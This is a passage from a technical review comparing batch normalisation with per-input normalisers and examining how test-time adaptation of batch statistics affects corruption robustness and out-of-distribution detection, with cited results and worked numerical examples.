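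The effect on an extreme value is easiest to see in a layer with one value x per image. If m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 1, the formulas simplify to

x̂ = x√(1 − α) / √(1 + αx²)

An activation of 6 stays at 6 when α = 0, but falls to 5.12 when α = 0.01 and to 2.65 when α = 0.1. The output stays below √((1 − α)/α) however large x becomes. When α = 1/n, this limit is √(n − 1), the same as for training with batches of n. The compromise therefore limits extreme values gradually, whereas ReAct and BATS cut them off at a fixed point.

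Summers and Dinneen recommend choosing α on validation data, having found that 1/n, the value one might expect to be best, was not. On ImageNet, the right α raised the accuracy of an already trained ResNet-152 by up to 0.6 percentage points. They did not test outlier detection, where the effect could help or hurt. Smaller extreme values should reduce overconfidence, but they would also weaken the signal for a detector that relies on extreme values.

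### Normalisers that ignore the batch

The other way to keep other inputs from affecting a result is to normalise each input on its own. Wu and He (2018) point out in *Group Normalization* that the main normalisation methods share BN's basic formula and differ only in Sᵢ, the set of activations used to compute the mean and standard deviation. In a convolutional network, each activation has an image number n, a channel number c and a position. The table below gives the sets for C channels split into G equal groups, with channels numbered from 0. The last column gives the number of values in each set for a batch of 32 images, 256 channels, a 14 by 14 grid and 32 groups.

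| Normaliser | Activations in Sᵢ | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | same c | 6,272 |
| Layer | same n | 50,176 |
| Instance | same n and same c | 196 |
| Group | same n and same ⌊c/(C/G)⌋ | 1,568 |

Channel c belongs to group number ⌊c/(C/G)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Group normalisation is the same as layer normalisation when there is a single group, and the same as instance normalisation when each group has one channel. All four methods then apply a learned scale and shift to each channel. Layer, instance and group normalisation only use activations with the same n, so they do the same calculation in training and at test time and need no running statistics.

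This independence can make outliers harder to detect. If every activation in an image doubles, these three methods produce the same output (ignoring ε), whereas the output of BN with running statistics changes. Instance normalisation also gives every image the same average in each channel. If an outlier makes a whole channel unusually active, that channel's average doesn't reflect this after normalisation.

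For classification, group normalisation is only slightly less accurate than BN. Wu and He trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 32 images on each graphics processor, computing BN's statistics separately on each. The validation error was 23.6% with BN, 24.1% with group normalisation, 25.3% with layer normalisation and 28.4% with instance normalisation. Group normalisation had a lower training error than BN, and Wu and He suggest that its validation error was higher because it lacks the helpful randomness that BN gets from changing batches.

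With fewer images per processor, BN loses its lead:

| Images per processor | Error with BN | Error with group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| 16 | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| 8 | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 24.1% |

Wu and He measured these errors with BN using fixed statistics, so the make-up of the validation batches had no effect. The damage came from training with poor estimates of the mean and variance. Recomputing the running statistics repaired only part of such damage in Wu and Johnson's similar network. Small batches are common in tasks such as object detection, where the images are so large that only one or two fit in memory at a time. For these tasks, a layer that normalises each input separately has advantages even when outliers are not a concern.

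Transformers, the networks behind most language models, mostly use layer normalisation or RMS normalisation, which divides by the root mean square without first subtracting the mean. Neither formula includes other users' inputs, but the batch can still affect the result through rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that this batch effect is why language models give varying answers even at settings meant to remove randomness. Berkowitz's summary of their article explains that kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, can calculate differently when the batch size changes. A tiny difference can then change one word and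 all the words after it. Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that the main cause is the varying load on the servers, which changes the batch size, and notes that their replacement kernels made the model Qwen3-8B fully repeatable. Morph, a company that sells AI code editing, has a page also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), which gives figures of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, and identical outputs with kernels that do not depend on the batch size. Engineers can remove this dependence without changing the model's design because it comes from how the software does the sums.

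### Overconfidence without batch normalisation

If mismatched running statistics were the whole cause of overconfidence, networks without them should not need a cap. Sun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with group normalisation and with weight normalisation, which rescales a network's weights instead of its activations. Activations again varied more between units for outliers than for normal images, and the cap again helped:

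| Normaliser | FPR95 without cap | FPR95 with cap | AUROC without cap | AUROC with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 58.41% | 31.43% | 86.17% | 92.95% |
| Group | 66.28% | 51.58% | 85.38% | 87.48% |
| Weight | 50.34% | 26.80% | 87.62% | 93.76% |

Without the cap, the network with group normalisation accepted more outliers than the one with BN. The network with weight normalisation accepted fewer, but still half of the outliers. The networks were trained separately, so the differences between rows may not come from the normalisers alone. The differences within each row are better evidence, since the network is the same with and without the cap.

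Sun and colleagues explain more broadly that training fits every network to its in-distribution data, whatever normaliser it uses, so outliers can produce abnormal activations in any network. They also cite earlier work showing that ReLU networks can produce arbitrarily high activations far from the training data. Mismatched statistics may well make overconfidence worse in a network with BN, but replacing BN does not eliminate it. The case for group or layer normalisation therefore has to rest on repeatability and on training with small batches.

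### Single-input detectors in 2025 and 2026

Later tests have been less favourable to the simple cap used in ReAct and BATS. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) compared detectors on eight combinations of dataset and network. Adding the cap to the energy score raised AUROC from 84.03% to 87.15% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but lowered it from 90.00% to 89.31% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The biggest gain, from 59.36% to 80.85%, was for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network that uses layer normalisation. This is further evidence that the overconfidence does not depend on BN.

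*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports a more general failure. Adding a 90th-percentile cap on activations to nine scores made the average result worse for every score on both of the older kinds of convolutional network tested. The measure was AUGRC, which reflects the errors left among the inputs that a detector accepts. The cap was applied to an earlier set of activations than in Sun and colleagues' original method, ReAct, so the result is stronger evidence against capping in general than against ReAct as designed.

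Guglielmo and Masana found a likely reason for the mixed results. They sorted each image's penultimate-layer activations by size and averaged them rank by rank. With ImageNet as the training data, outliers had higher top activations than normal images, as Sun and colleagues had reported. With CIFAR-10, outliers had lower top activations than normal images, so a cap on high activations has little to correct.

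Their own method replaces an image's largest activation with the average largest activation among in-distribution images, its second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every image then has the same set of activation values, and only their arrangement among the units differs. This raised the AUROC of the energy score to 86.55% for the ResNet-50 and to 84.86% for ConvNeXt-B. Unusually high activations are only part of the problem, since on ImageNet, raising only the activations below the in-distribution averages helped about as much as lowering only those above them (2.17 points of AUROC compared with 2.01).

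Other successors to ReAct rescale activations instead of capping them. SCALE, from 2024, divides the sum of an image's penultimate activations by the sum of its largest ones to get a ratio r, then multiplies every activation by exp(r). If the largest activations make up 60% of the total, r is 1.67 and the multiplier is 5.3. At 80%, r is 1.25 and the multiplier is 3.5. Outliers tend to have their activation concentrated in a few units, so SCALE raises their logits less.

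Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested such methods on ten ImageNet networks, using the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. The table gives the average AUROC over five sets of outliers, two of them near:

| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B1 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | Average of all ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.21% | 79.47% | 80.62% | 80.33% | 80.97% |
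| Energy | 83.71% | 66.60% | 72.05% | 57.63% | 73.91% |
| ReAct with energy | 86.92% | 77.71% | 78.71% | 80.10% | 82.05% |
| SCALE with energy | 90.24% | 50.79% | 68.31% | 64.32% | 71.28% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 90.65% | 82.52% | 82.92% | 86.32% | 85.81% |

On the ResNet-50, the newer methods are clearly better than ReAct. Across all ten networks, however, SCALE does worse than the softmax baseline from 2016, and ReAct is only about one point better. On FPR95, ReAct and the baseline are nearly equal (65.67% and 65.47%). BATS is missing because it only works on networks with BN.

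*CORE* (2026) attributes the failure of ASH, a close relative of SCALE, on vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 to layer normalisation. Kim and colleagues and Guglielmo and Masana instead attribute it to negative activations. SCALE's ratio is meaningful only if all the activations are positive or zero, as they are after ReLU, because negative activations cancel positive ones in the sums. EfficientNet-B1 supports the second explanation, because it uses BN but can have negative penultimate activations, and SCALE performs close to chance on it.

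Kim and colleagues' method computes the ratio from absolute values, so nothing cancels. It then reduces the ratio according to how much of the evidence in the penultimate layer counts against the predicted class. It needs no training data and had the best average AUROC and FPR95 of the methods in their main comparison. They acknowledge that it still trails detectors that measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Such detectors can also judge one input at a time, but they need the training data or a stored summary of it.

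## The case for adapting the statistics to the test batch

Suppose a hospital's new scanner produces brighter images with lower contrast than the old one. The diseases are the same, but the running statistics describe scans from the old machine. Judging each scan on its own helps little because every scan now looks unusual, so a detector would have to flag them all or accept images on which the classifier is no longer reliable. A batch of new scans shows what the machine's images have in common, without doctors having to label them.

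In the simplest case, batch statistics remove such a change completely. Suppose the new scanner turns every activation z in a channel into az + b, where a is greater than zero. If the old activations had mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new ones have mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ. Normalising a new activation by these values gives

(az + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (z − μ) / σ

which is what the network would have computed for a scan from the old machine. With μ = 0, σ = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 3, activations of −1 and 1 become 2.5 and 3.5. Running statistics leave both values as they are, so ReLU lets both through, although it used to block the first. Batch statistics turn them back into −1 and 1.

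### New statistics for corrupted images

Real corruptions are less regular, but new statistics still help a great deal. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested this on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at five levels of severity. They put images with the same corruption and severity into batches of n and had BN use each batch's statistics. Their main measure, for which lower is better, was the mean corruption error (mCE). This is a network's error on each corruption divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, then averaged across corruptions.

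With running statistics, a standard ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% and classified 39.2% of the corrupted images correctly. With statistics from all 50,000 images, the mCE fell to 62.2% and accuracy rose to 50.7%. When Schneider and colleagues blended the batch statistics with the running ones, batches of only eight images gave an mCE of 65.0% and an accuracy of 48.6%. They tested 25 networks, and every family of networks improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE. Networks already trained to resist corruption improved too, and the best ResNet-50 of this kind went from an mCE of 53.6% to 45.4%.

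These gains suggest that the corrupted images still produce useful features but with the wrong means and variances, since correcting those statistics could not restore features that the corruption had destroyed. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation had an mCE of 72.4%, better than BN with running statistics but 10 points worse than BN with adapted statistics.

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, tested the same replacement at about the same time. They point out that large online services already process inputs in batches for speed, so computing the new statistics adds almost no work. Their ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 60.28%. It was slightly less confident on corrupted images than with running statistics, and more accurate at any given level of confidence.

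Nado and colleagues also tried using batch statistics in only the last BN layer. This did worse than using the running statistics in every layer, because the last layer could not undo the distortions that had built up in earlier layers. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues got nearly all the benefit of limiting extreme activations by limiting them only in the last block.

### Blending old and new statistics

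Small batches give noisy estimates of the mean and variance. Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 needed batches of about eight images to do better with batch statistics alone than with running statistics. Most of the improvement came by 16 to 32 images. Nado and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at about 100 images on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and at 100 to 250 on ImageNet-C.

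For small batches, Schneider and colleagues combine the running statistics μₛ and σₛ² with the batch statistics μₜ and σₜ²:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) × μₛ + n/(N + n) × μₜ

σ̄² = N/(N + n) × σₛ² + n/(N + n) × σₜ²

The number N works like a count of imaginary training images added to the n real images in the test batch. Setting N = 0 gives pure batch statistics, and a very large N gives running statistics. The suggested N is between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

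For example, suppose a channel has a running mean of 0 and a running variance of 1, a batch of eight images has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, and N is 16. The running statistics get a weight of 2/3 and the batch statistics 1/3, so the blended mean is 1 and the blended variance is 2. An activation of 3, the batch mean, is normalised to 3 with the running statistics, 0 with the batch statistics and 1.41 (2/√2) with the blend. With a batch of 128 images that has the same mean and variance, the blend would give 0.17.

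With N = 16, even a single image lowered the mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%. This version needs no other test inputs, so each input can still be judged on its own. It is nearly the same as Summers and Dinneen's compromise with α = 1/17. The formula for the mean is identical, but their variance also includes a term for the distance between the two means. In the example with eight images, that term would raise the variance from 2 to 4 and lower the output from 1.41 to 1.

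Schneider and colleagues analyse the choice of N by estimating the error in the blended statistics. If μₜ and σₜ² now stand for the true test values, and the n values are independent, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

[N²(μₜ − μₛ)² + nσₜ²] / (N + n)²

The first term comes from using an outdated mean, and the second from estimating the new mean with few values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value, N = σₜ²/(μₜ − μₛ)². This is 16 for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation and 1 for a shift of a whole standard deviation. The best blend therefore depends on the size of the shift, which an engineer usually doesn't know in advance.

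The size of the shift also depends on the layer. In the ResNet-50, Schneider and colleagues found the largest shifts in the early and late layers that reduce the size of the grid. Lim, Kim and colleagues' *TTN* (2023) therefore gives different parts of the network different blending weights, according to how sensitive they are to a shift. Other papers use "TTN" for a different method, test-time normalisation with plain batch statistics.

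A network can adapt to new data without making every result depend on its batch. Nado and colleagues took the statistics from the first batch of each corrupted test set and used them for all later batches, with only a slight loss of performance. The statistics need to fit the corruption, but they can come from an earlier batch than the one the network is classifying. A hospital could collect one batch from its new scanner, check it for unsuitable images, compute new statistics and use them for all later scans. One patient's images would then no longer affect another patient's result.

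### Where new statistics do not help

Statistics from the test batch can only correct a change that its inputs share. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch contained many corruptions and severities, adapting the statistics lowered the ResNet-50's classification error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Group normalisation, which treats each image separately, had an error of 57.3%. Nado and colleagues, however, found that even with up to 19 corruptions in a batch, confidence matched accuracy better with batch statistics than with running ones.

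If there is no such change to correct, batch statistics only add noise. They lowered the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 62.02% to 58.32% on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs selected in the same way as ImageNet's. Nado and colleagues also assume that test images arrive independently, but a long run of images from one class would move the batch mean even if none of them were corrupted.

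The benefit can also disappear after training on very large datasets. Schneider and colleagues tested two networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Adapting the statistics barely changed the smaller network's mCE, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and worsened the larger one's from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues saw a similar loss in a network trained on 300 million images. They suggest that such large training sets already include images resembling the corrupted ones, which makes the running statistics more reliable than those of a small test batch.

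### Matching the whole distribution

The mean and variance describe a channel's distribution fully only if it is Gaussian. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, match 101 percentiles instead. Before deployment, they record every channel's percentiles from the 0th to the 100th on 10,000 training images. For each test batch, they compute the same percentiles and move each activation to the corresponding place in the training distribution:

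new value = pⱼ + (x − qⱼ) / (qⱼ₊₁ − qⱼ) × (pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ)

Here x lies between the test percentiles qⱼ and qⱼ₊₁, and p stands for the training percentiles. If the 60th and 61st percentiles are 4.0 and 4.2 in the test batch and 1.0 and 1.1 in the training data, an activation of 4.1 becomes 1.05.

The correction comes after the normalisation layer, so it also works in networks with group or layer normalisation. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the middle severity, with batches of 512. ViT-Base is a vision transformer.

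| Network | Normaliser | No adaptation | Batch mean and variance | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Batch | 41.6% | 53.1% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Group | 55.7% | does not apply | 58.1% |
| ViT-Base, pre-trained on a larger dataset | Layer | 60.0% | does not apply | 63.8% |
| ViT-Base, trained only on ImageNet | Layer | 49.7% | does not apply | 52.7% |

For the network with BN, adapting the mean and variance had already produced most of the gain. Percentile matching is more of an advance for the networks in the other three rows, but it makes their results depend on the batch. Small batches are also a problem because they rarely contain the most extreme values. With batches of 128, the gain for group normalisation shrank to 0.9 points at the middle severity, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points at the mildest.

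Mehrbod and colleagues did not test outlier detection, but the formula implies that percentile matching can hide outliers more than BN does. In the earlier mixture with m = 6 and r = 0.1, running statistics put the outliers at 6 and batch statistics put them at 2.62. Percentile matching would map them to the top tenth of the training distribution, where the average is about 1.75, even if they were a hundred times further away.

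### Adapting the scale and shift as well

Replacing the mean and variance leaves BN's learned scale γ and shift β as they were. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues adapt these too in *Tent* (2020). Their method normalises each test batch by its own statistics and then computes the entropy of each prediction:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy is zero if the classifier gives all the probability to one class, and highest if it gives every class the same probability. Tent changes γ and β by a small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy of the batch. This step needs no labels, but without them Tent cannot check whether a more confident prediction is right.

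Suppose the class probabilities for an image are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which gives an entropy of 0.80. Doubling all the logits changes the probabilities to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 and lowers the entropy to 0.35. The model predicts the same class with more confidence. Its confidence would rise just as much for an image of an unknown class with the same logits.

Tent normally keeps its changes from one batch to the next, so an input's result can depend on earlier batches as well as its own. When Mehrbod and colleagues reset the network after every batch, Tent's accuracy on the ResNet-50 with BN was 53.1%, the same as with batch statistics alone. A single step makes little difference, and any larger effect has to build up over many batches.

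### What adaptation costs an outlier detector

The correction that helps with a new scanner can also hide a batch made only of outliers, as the mixture example showed. A blend leaves part of the shift in place. If every input in a batch of n is an outlier with an activation drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and variance 1, the blended variance is about 1 and the outliers' mean after normalisation is about 6N/(N + n). With N = 16, this is 4 for a batch of eight but only 0.67 for a batch of 128. Larger batches therefore remove more of the shift, which helps when the shift is harmless but makes outliers harder to detect.

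This does not mean that adaptation always harms detection. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, mixed corrupted images of known classes with corrupted outliers. The outliers were house numbers for the two CIFAR datasets and photographs of unfamiliar objects for the two ImageNet ones. Batches contained 200 images, or 64 for ImageNet-C, and every corruption was at its highest severity. Each cell gives the accuracy on known classes, then the AUROC, both in per cent:

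| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running statistics | 81.73 / 77.89 | 53.25 / 60.55 | 22.29 / 53.79 | 28.21 / 49.63 |
| Batch statistics | 84.20 / 80.40 | 57.16 / 72.45 | 37.00 / 61.06 | 43.57 / 55.89 |
| Tent | 79.38 / 65.39 | 54.74 / 65.00 | 28.96 / 49.78 | 45.82 / 51.34 |
| OSTTA | 84.44 / 72.74 | 60.03 / 75.37 | 37.29 / 55.66 | 47.91 / 52.93 |
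| Tent with UniEnt | 84.31 / 92.28 | 59.07 / 89.28 | 37.23 / 63.92 | 47.53 / 56.33 |
| Tent with Zhao and colleagues' method | 84.34 / 93.75 | 59.39 / 91.54 | 37.32 / 64.01 | 48.01 / 57.35 |

The best argument for adaptation is probably that it can help the detector as well as the classifier. Batch statistics improved both accuracy and AUROC on all four datasets, even when the batches contained outliers. With running statistics, detection on ImageNet-C was no better than guessing. A network that can barely recognise corrupted images of known classes has little basis for distinguishing them from corrupted images of unknown classes.

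Tent's AUROC was lower than that of batch statistics alone on all four datasets, and its accuracy was lower on three. Zhao and colleagues trace the damage to the length of the feature vector h, which holds the activations just before the final layer. Leaving out any bias term, the logit for a class with weights w is

‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and h. Tent does not change w, so it can raise confidence either by making h longer or by turning it towards the right class. In their CIFAR-10-C experiment, the vectors became longer for all inputs, including the outliers. This increases confidence without separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

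The kind of outlier also affects the result. In *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) combined CIFAR-10-C with an equal number of outliers from five sources. Their main measure is the harmonic mean of the share of known images that the system accepts and classifies correctly and the share of outliers that it rejects.

| Outliers | No adaptation | BN adaptation | Lin and colleagues' method |
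|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 81.78% | 47.77% | 88.35% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 74.92% | 64.54% | 89.47% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 74.80% | 74.29% | 83.64% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 68.32% | 71.95% | 74.04% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.07% | 71.01% | 72.58% |

BN adaptation hurt performance when the outliers were noise or digits but helped with the two sets that most resemble CIFAR-10. With noise, the share of known images classified correctly fell from 69% to 39%, and the share of outliers rejected fell from almost 100% to 61%. The mixture example may explain this. When half the batch consists of outliers at distance m, the variance rises from 1 to 1 + m²/4, so distant outliers compress the differences between the known images, while near ones barely affect them. The pattern did not hold on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, where BN adaptation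 did worse than no adaptation with all three sets of outliers.

Li and Shelhamer's June 2026 benchmark also bears on how batch size and outlier share affect this balance.

### Filtering outliers out of the update

Open-set methods try to keep the benefits of adaptation by identifying likely outliers and treating them differently. EATA, a successor to Tent, applies a simple filter, updating the network only on inputs with entropy below a fixed threshold (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023). EATA was designed to avoid unreliable and redundant inputs, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests it also achieved a higher AUROC than Tent on CIFAR-10-C (84.32% versus 65.39%).

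OSTTA (2023) leaves an input out of the entropy loss if the adapted network is less confident about it than the original network was. This restored the accuracy that Tent had lost on CIFAR-10-C, but on three of the four datasets AUROC was still lower than with batch statistics alone.

UniEnt (2024) also uses the suspected outliers. It fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the inputs' scores and treats one group as known and the other as unknown. It lowers the entropy of the network's predictions for the first group and raises it for the second. On CIFAR-10-C, this increased Tent's AUROC from 65.39% to 92.28%. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, since all the outliers were house numbers and each update trained the network to be unsure about them. On ImageNet-C, UniEnt was only 0.44 points better than batch statistics alone.

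These filters control which inputs affect γ and β, but they do not keep outliers out of the mean and variance. OSTTA and UniEnt filter inputs using the network's features or outputs, which are available only after the whole batch has passed through BN. If BN uses batch statistics, the outliers have already affected the normalisation of the known images and the scores that the filter uses, and removing them from the loss does not undo this. A second pass could compute new statistics from the accepted inputs, but the first pass would still determine which inputs were accepted.

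SoTTA (2023) and STAMP (2024) adapt from a memory of selected inputs instead of relying only on the current batch. SoTTA chooses inputs with high confidence and balances them across the predicted classes. STAMP weights inputs differently when it minimises entropy over what *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) calls a stable memory bank. A memory can also protect BN's statistics, but only if BN computes them from the stored inputs. If BN still uses the incoming batch, outliers in that batch affect the results just as they do in OSTTA. Outliers can also affect statistics computed from the memory, because one with high confidence can pass the filter that selects the stored inputs.

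### Open-set methods in 2026

Zhao and colleagues tested how well entropy filters separate known from unknown images. They chose the best threshold for each dataset using labels that a deployed system would not have. The filter still sorted only 76.0% of images correctly on CIFAR-10-C and 67.1% on ImageNet-C. Because of these errors, a method like UniEnt would make the network more confident about some outliers and less confident about some known images.

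Their own method still updates only BN's parameters, but uses new losses to do so. One turns the features of accepted inputs towards the average for their predicted class, which raises confidence without making the feature vectors longer. Another shrinks the activations of suspected outliers. Compared with UniEnt on top of Tent, accuracy rose by 0.03 to 0.48 points and AUROC by 0.09 to 2.26 points across the four datasets. On CIFAR-10-C, the second loss raised AUROC from 85.63% to 93.75% but lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 84.34%, so there is still some conflict between the two goals.

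Lin and colleagues filter inputs using a score based on the angle between an input's features and the nearest class prototype. They use the final layer's weights for each class as its prototype, or typical example. For each batch, they choose the threshold that makes the scores within the two resulting groups as similar as possible. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 would give a threshold between 0.2 and 0.6. The method then adapts the network on the accepted inputs and gradually moves the prototypes towards the new data. It always looks for two groups, so it may split a batch that contains only one kind of input.

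Their tests also offer some evidence that the statistics matter. With noise as the outliers, the new filter and entropy minimisation alone scored 86.05% on the harmonic mean, while Tent scored 50.60% with the same filter. The filter therefore can't explain the 35-point gap, and the source of BN's mean and variance is an obvious candidate. The full method gained most from moving the prototypes, which raised the score from 78.62% to 89.47% with digits as the outliers. Lin and colleagues don't report AUROC, so these gains can't be compared directly with those of Zhao and colleagues.

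Bian, Luo and colleagues questioned whether matching statistics is enough in *Beyond Domain Alignment* (November 2026). They studied DOCO, a method by Yang, Chen and Huang that applies a similar idea to a vision transformer without BN. DOCO adjusts a few extra input vectors until the mean and standard deviation of the final features match those of the training data. It computes the test statistics only from inputs it classifies as in-distribution, so here the filter does protect the statistics, to the extent that it classifies inputs correctly.

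Bian and colleagues give a simple example in which the batch statistics are perfect but the classifier's answers are wrong. Suppose four classes have the features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a corruption reverses every sign. The set of four points stays the same, so its means, variances and pairwise similarities are unchanged. But each image now has the features of the opposite class, so the classifier gets all four wrong. Batch statistics do not identify which image belongs to which class. In a test of DOCO itself, the objective improved at all 27 checkpoints, yet the correct class's score fell relative to its rivals in 51.9% of 865 comparisons.

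Their remedy is to train a small extra network on pairs of clean and corrupted images before deployment. It learns to change the features of a corrupted image so that the classifier responds as it would to the clean version. At test time, the extra network stays fixed, while a steadier version of DOCO continues to adapt. They tested this on ImageNet-C with six sets of outliers, equal numbers of known and unknown images, and four corruptions in every batch:

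| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.5% | 57.2% |
| DOCO | 54.1% | 73.0% |
| Bian and colleagues' full method | 61.0% | 78.1% |

When each batch contained only one corruption, the gains over DOCO were smaller: 2.8 points of accuracy and 1.1 of AUROC. In the mixed batches, switching on the extra network and changing nothing else added 5.5 points of accuracy and 2.2 of AUROC. This network corrects each image separately, using what it learned before deployment, so much of the improvement over DOCO came from correcting images individually. Unlike batch statistics, the network requires labelled training images and simulated corruptions in advance.

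## The case for using the batch as evidence of an outlier

Some outliers that are hard to recognise individually are easy to recognise as a group. Suppose a channel's activations follow N(0, 1) for in-distribution inputs and N(0.5, 1) for outliers. A score based on one input's activation has an AUROC of only 64%. But if 64 inputs come from the same source, their average has a standard deviation of 1/8, so the averages for the two kinds of batch differ by four standard deviations. Scoring whole batches by their average gives an AUROC of 99.8%, using evidence that is unavailable to a detector that scores each input separately.

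A batch can also show what is currently normal. *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a cat, which is normal in a batch of cats but anomalous in a batch of dogs. Similarly, when a factory switches to a new product, the other items on the line show what the product should look like, even if no one has labelled an example yet.

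Researchers have built detectors on each kind of evidence. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) compares a batch from one source with the training data. Li and colleagues compare each input with the majority of its batch. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) cuts a single image into patches and uses those as the batch, so it needs no other test inputs.

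### Outliers that look too likely

Song and colleagues worked with generative models, which learn a probability distribution over images instead of a set of classes. Such a model gives each image a likelihood, and an obvious way to find outliers is to flag images with low likelihoods.

One of their models was RealNVP, a kind of generative model called a normalising flow. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes a flow as an invertible function f that turns the data into a simple base distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood of an image x is then

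log p(x) = log φ(f(x)) + log |det J|

where φ is the density of the Gaussian and the determinant of J, the matrix of f's derivatives, measures how much f stretches the space around x. RealNVP builds f from coupling layers. Each one splits its input into two parts, x and y, and computes

x′ = x

y′ = s(x) × y + t(x)

The functions s and t are neural networks, and in Song and colleagues' version they contain BN layers. The coupling layer is easy to invert because x passes through it unchanged, so s and t can be recomputed from x and their effect undone.

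Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean a higher likelihood. A RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.48 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.44 on images of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model's average log-likelihood was about 3,200 bits higher for the house numbers, which were not in its training data, than for the CIFAR-10 images.

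Song and colleagues argue that this should be expected when a model cannot fit its training data exactly. Suppose the data cluster tightly around −1 and +1 and the model is a single Gaussian. The best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its density is highest at 0, a value the data almost never take.

All these likelihoods came from evaluation mode. When Song and colleagues switched to training mode, with every batch drawn from one dataset, the likelihood of the outliers collapsed:

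| Training data of the RealNVP | Test images | Evaluation mode | Training mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Handwritten digits | 1.74 | 9.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.44 | 11.10 |

The effect was even larger for artificial house numbers from a second RealNVP, whose scores rose from 2.88 to 328 bits per dimension. The scores of in-distribution images hardly changed. The model was trained in the usual way, without any outliers.

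### The two-variable example

Song and colleagues explain the collapse with images that have just two values. In the training data, x₁ is very close to either −1 or +1, equally often, and x₂ is always 0. The flow has one coupling layer:

z₁ = x₁

z₂ = x₂ + γ(x₁ − E)/√V + β

In training mode, E and V are the mean and variance of x₁ in the current batch. In evaluation mode, they are those of the training data, which are 0 and 1. The determinant is 1, so the log-likelihood is

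−log 2π − z₁²/2 − z₂²/2

where −log 2π is −1.84. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the training data have z₁² = z₂² = 1, and their log-likelihood is −2.84 in both modes.

If the outliers' x₁ values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, with x₂ still 0, the mean square of x₁ is 1/12. In evaluation mode z₂ equals x₁, so the average log-likelihood is −1.84 − 1/24 − 1/24 = −1.92. In training mode the batch variance is also 1/12, and dividing by its square root multiplies x₁ by 3.46. This raises the mean square of z₂ to 1 and lowers the average log-likelihood to −1.84 − 1/24 − 1/2 = −2.38.

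The outliers therefore still look more likely than the training data, which are at −2.84. Only the change between the two modes reveals them, which is 0.46 for the outliers and zero for the training data. The log-likelihood can also rise in training mode, as it would from −4.84 to −3.84 if x₁ were spread evenly between −3 and 3. A detector should therefore test for a large change in either direction.

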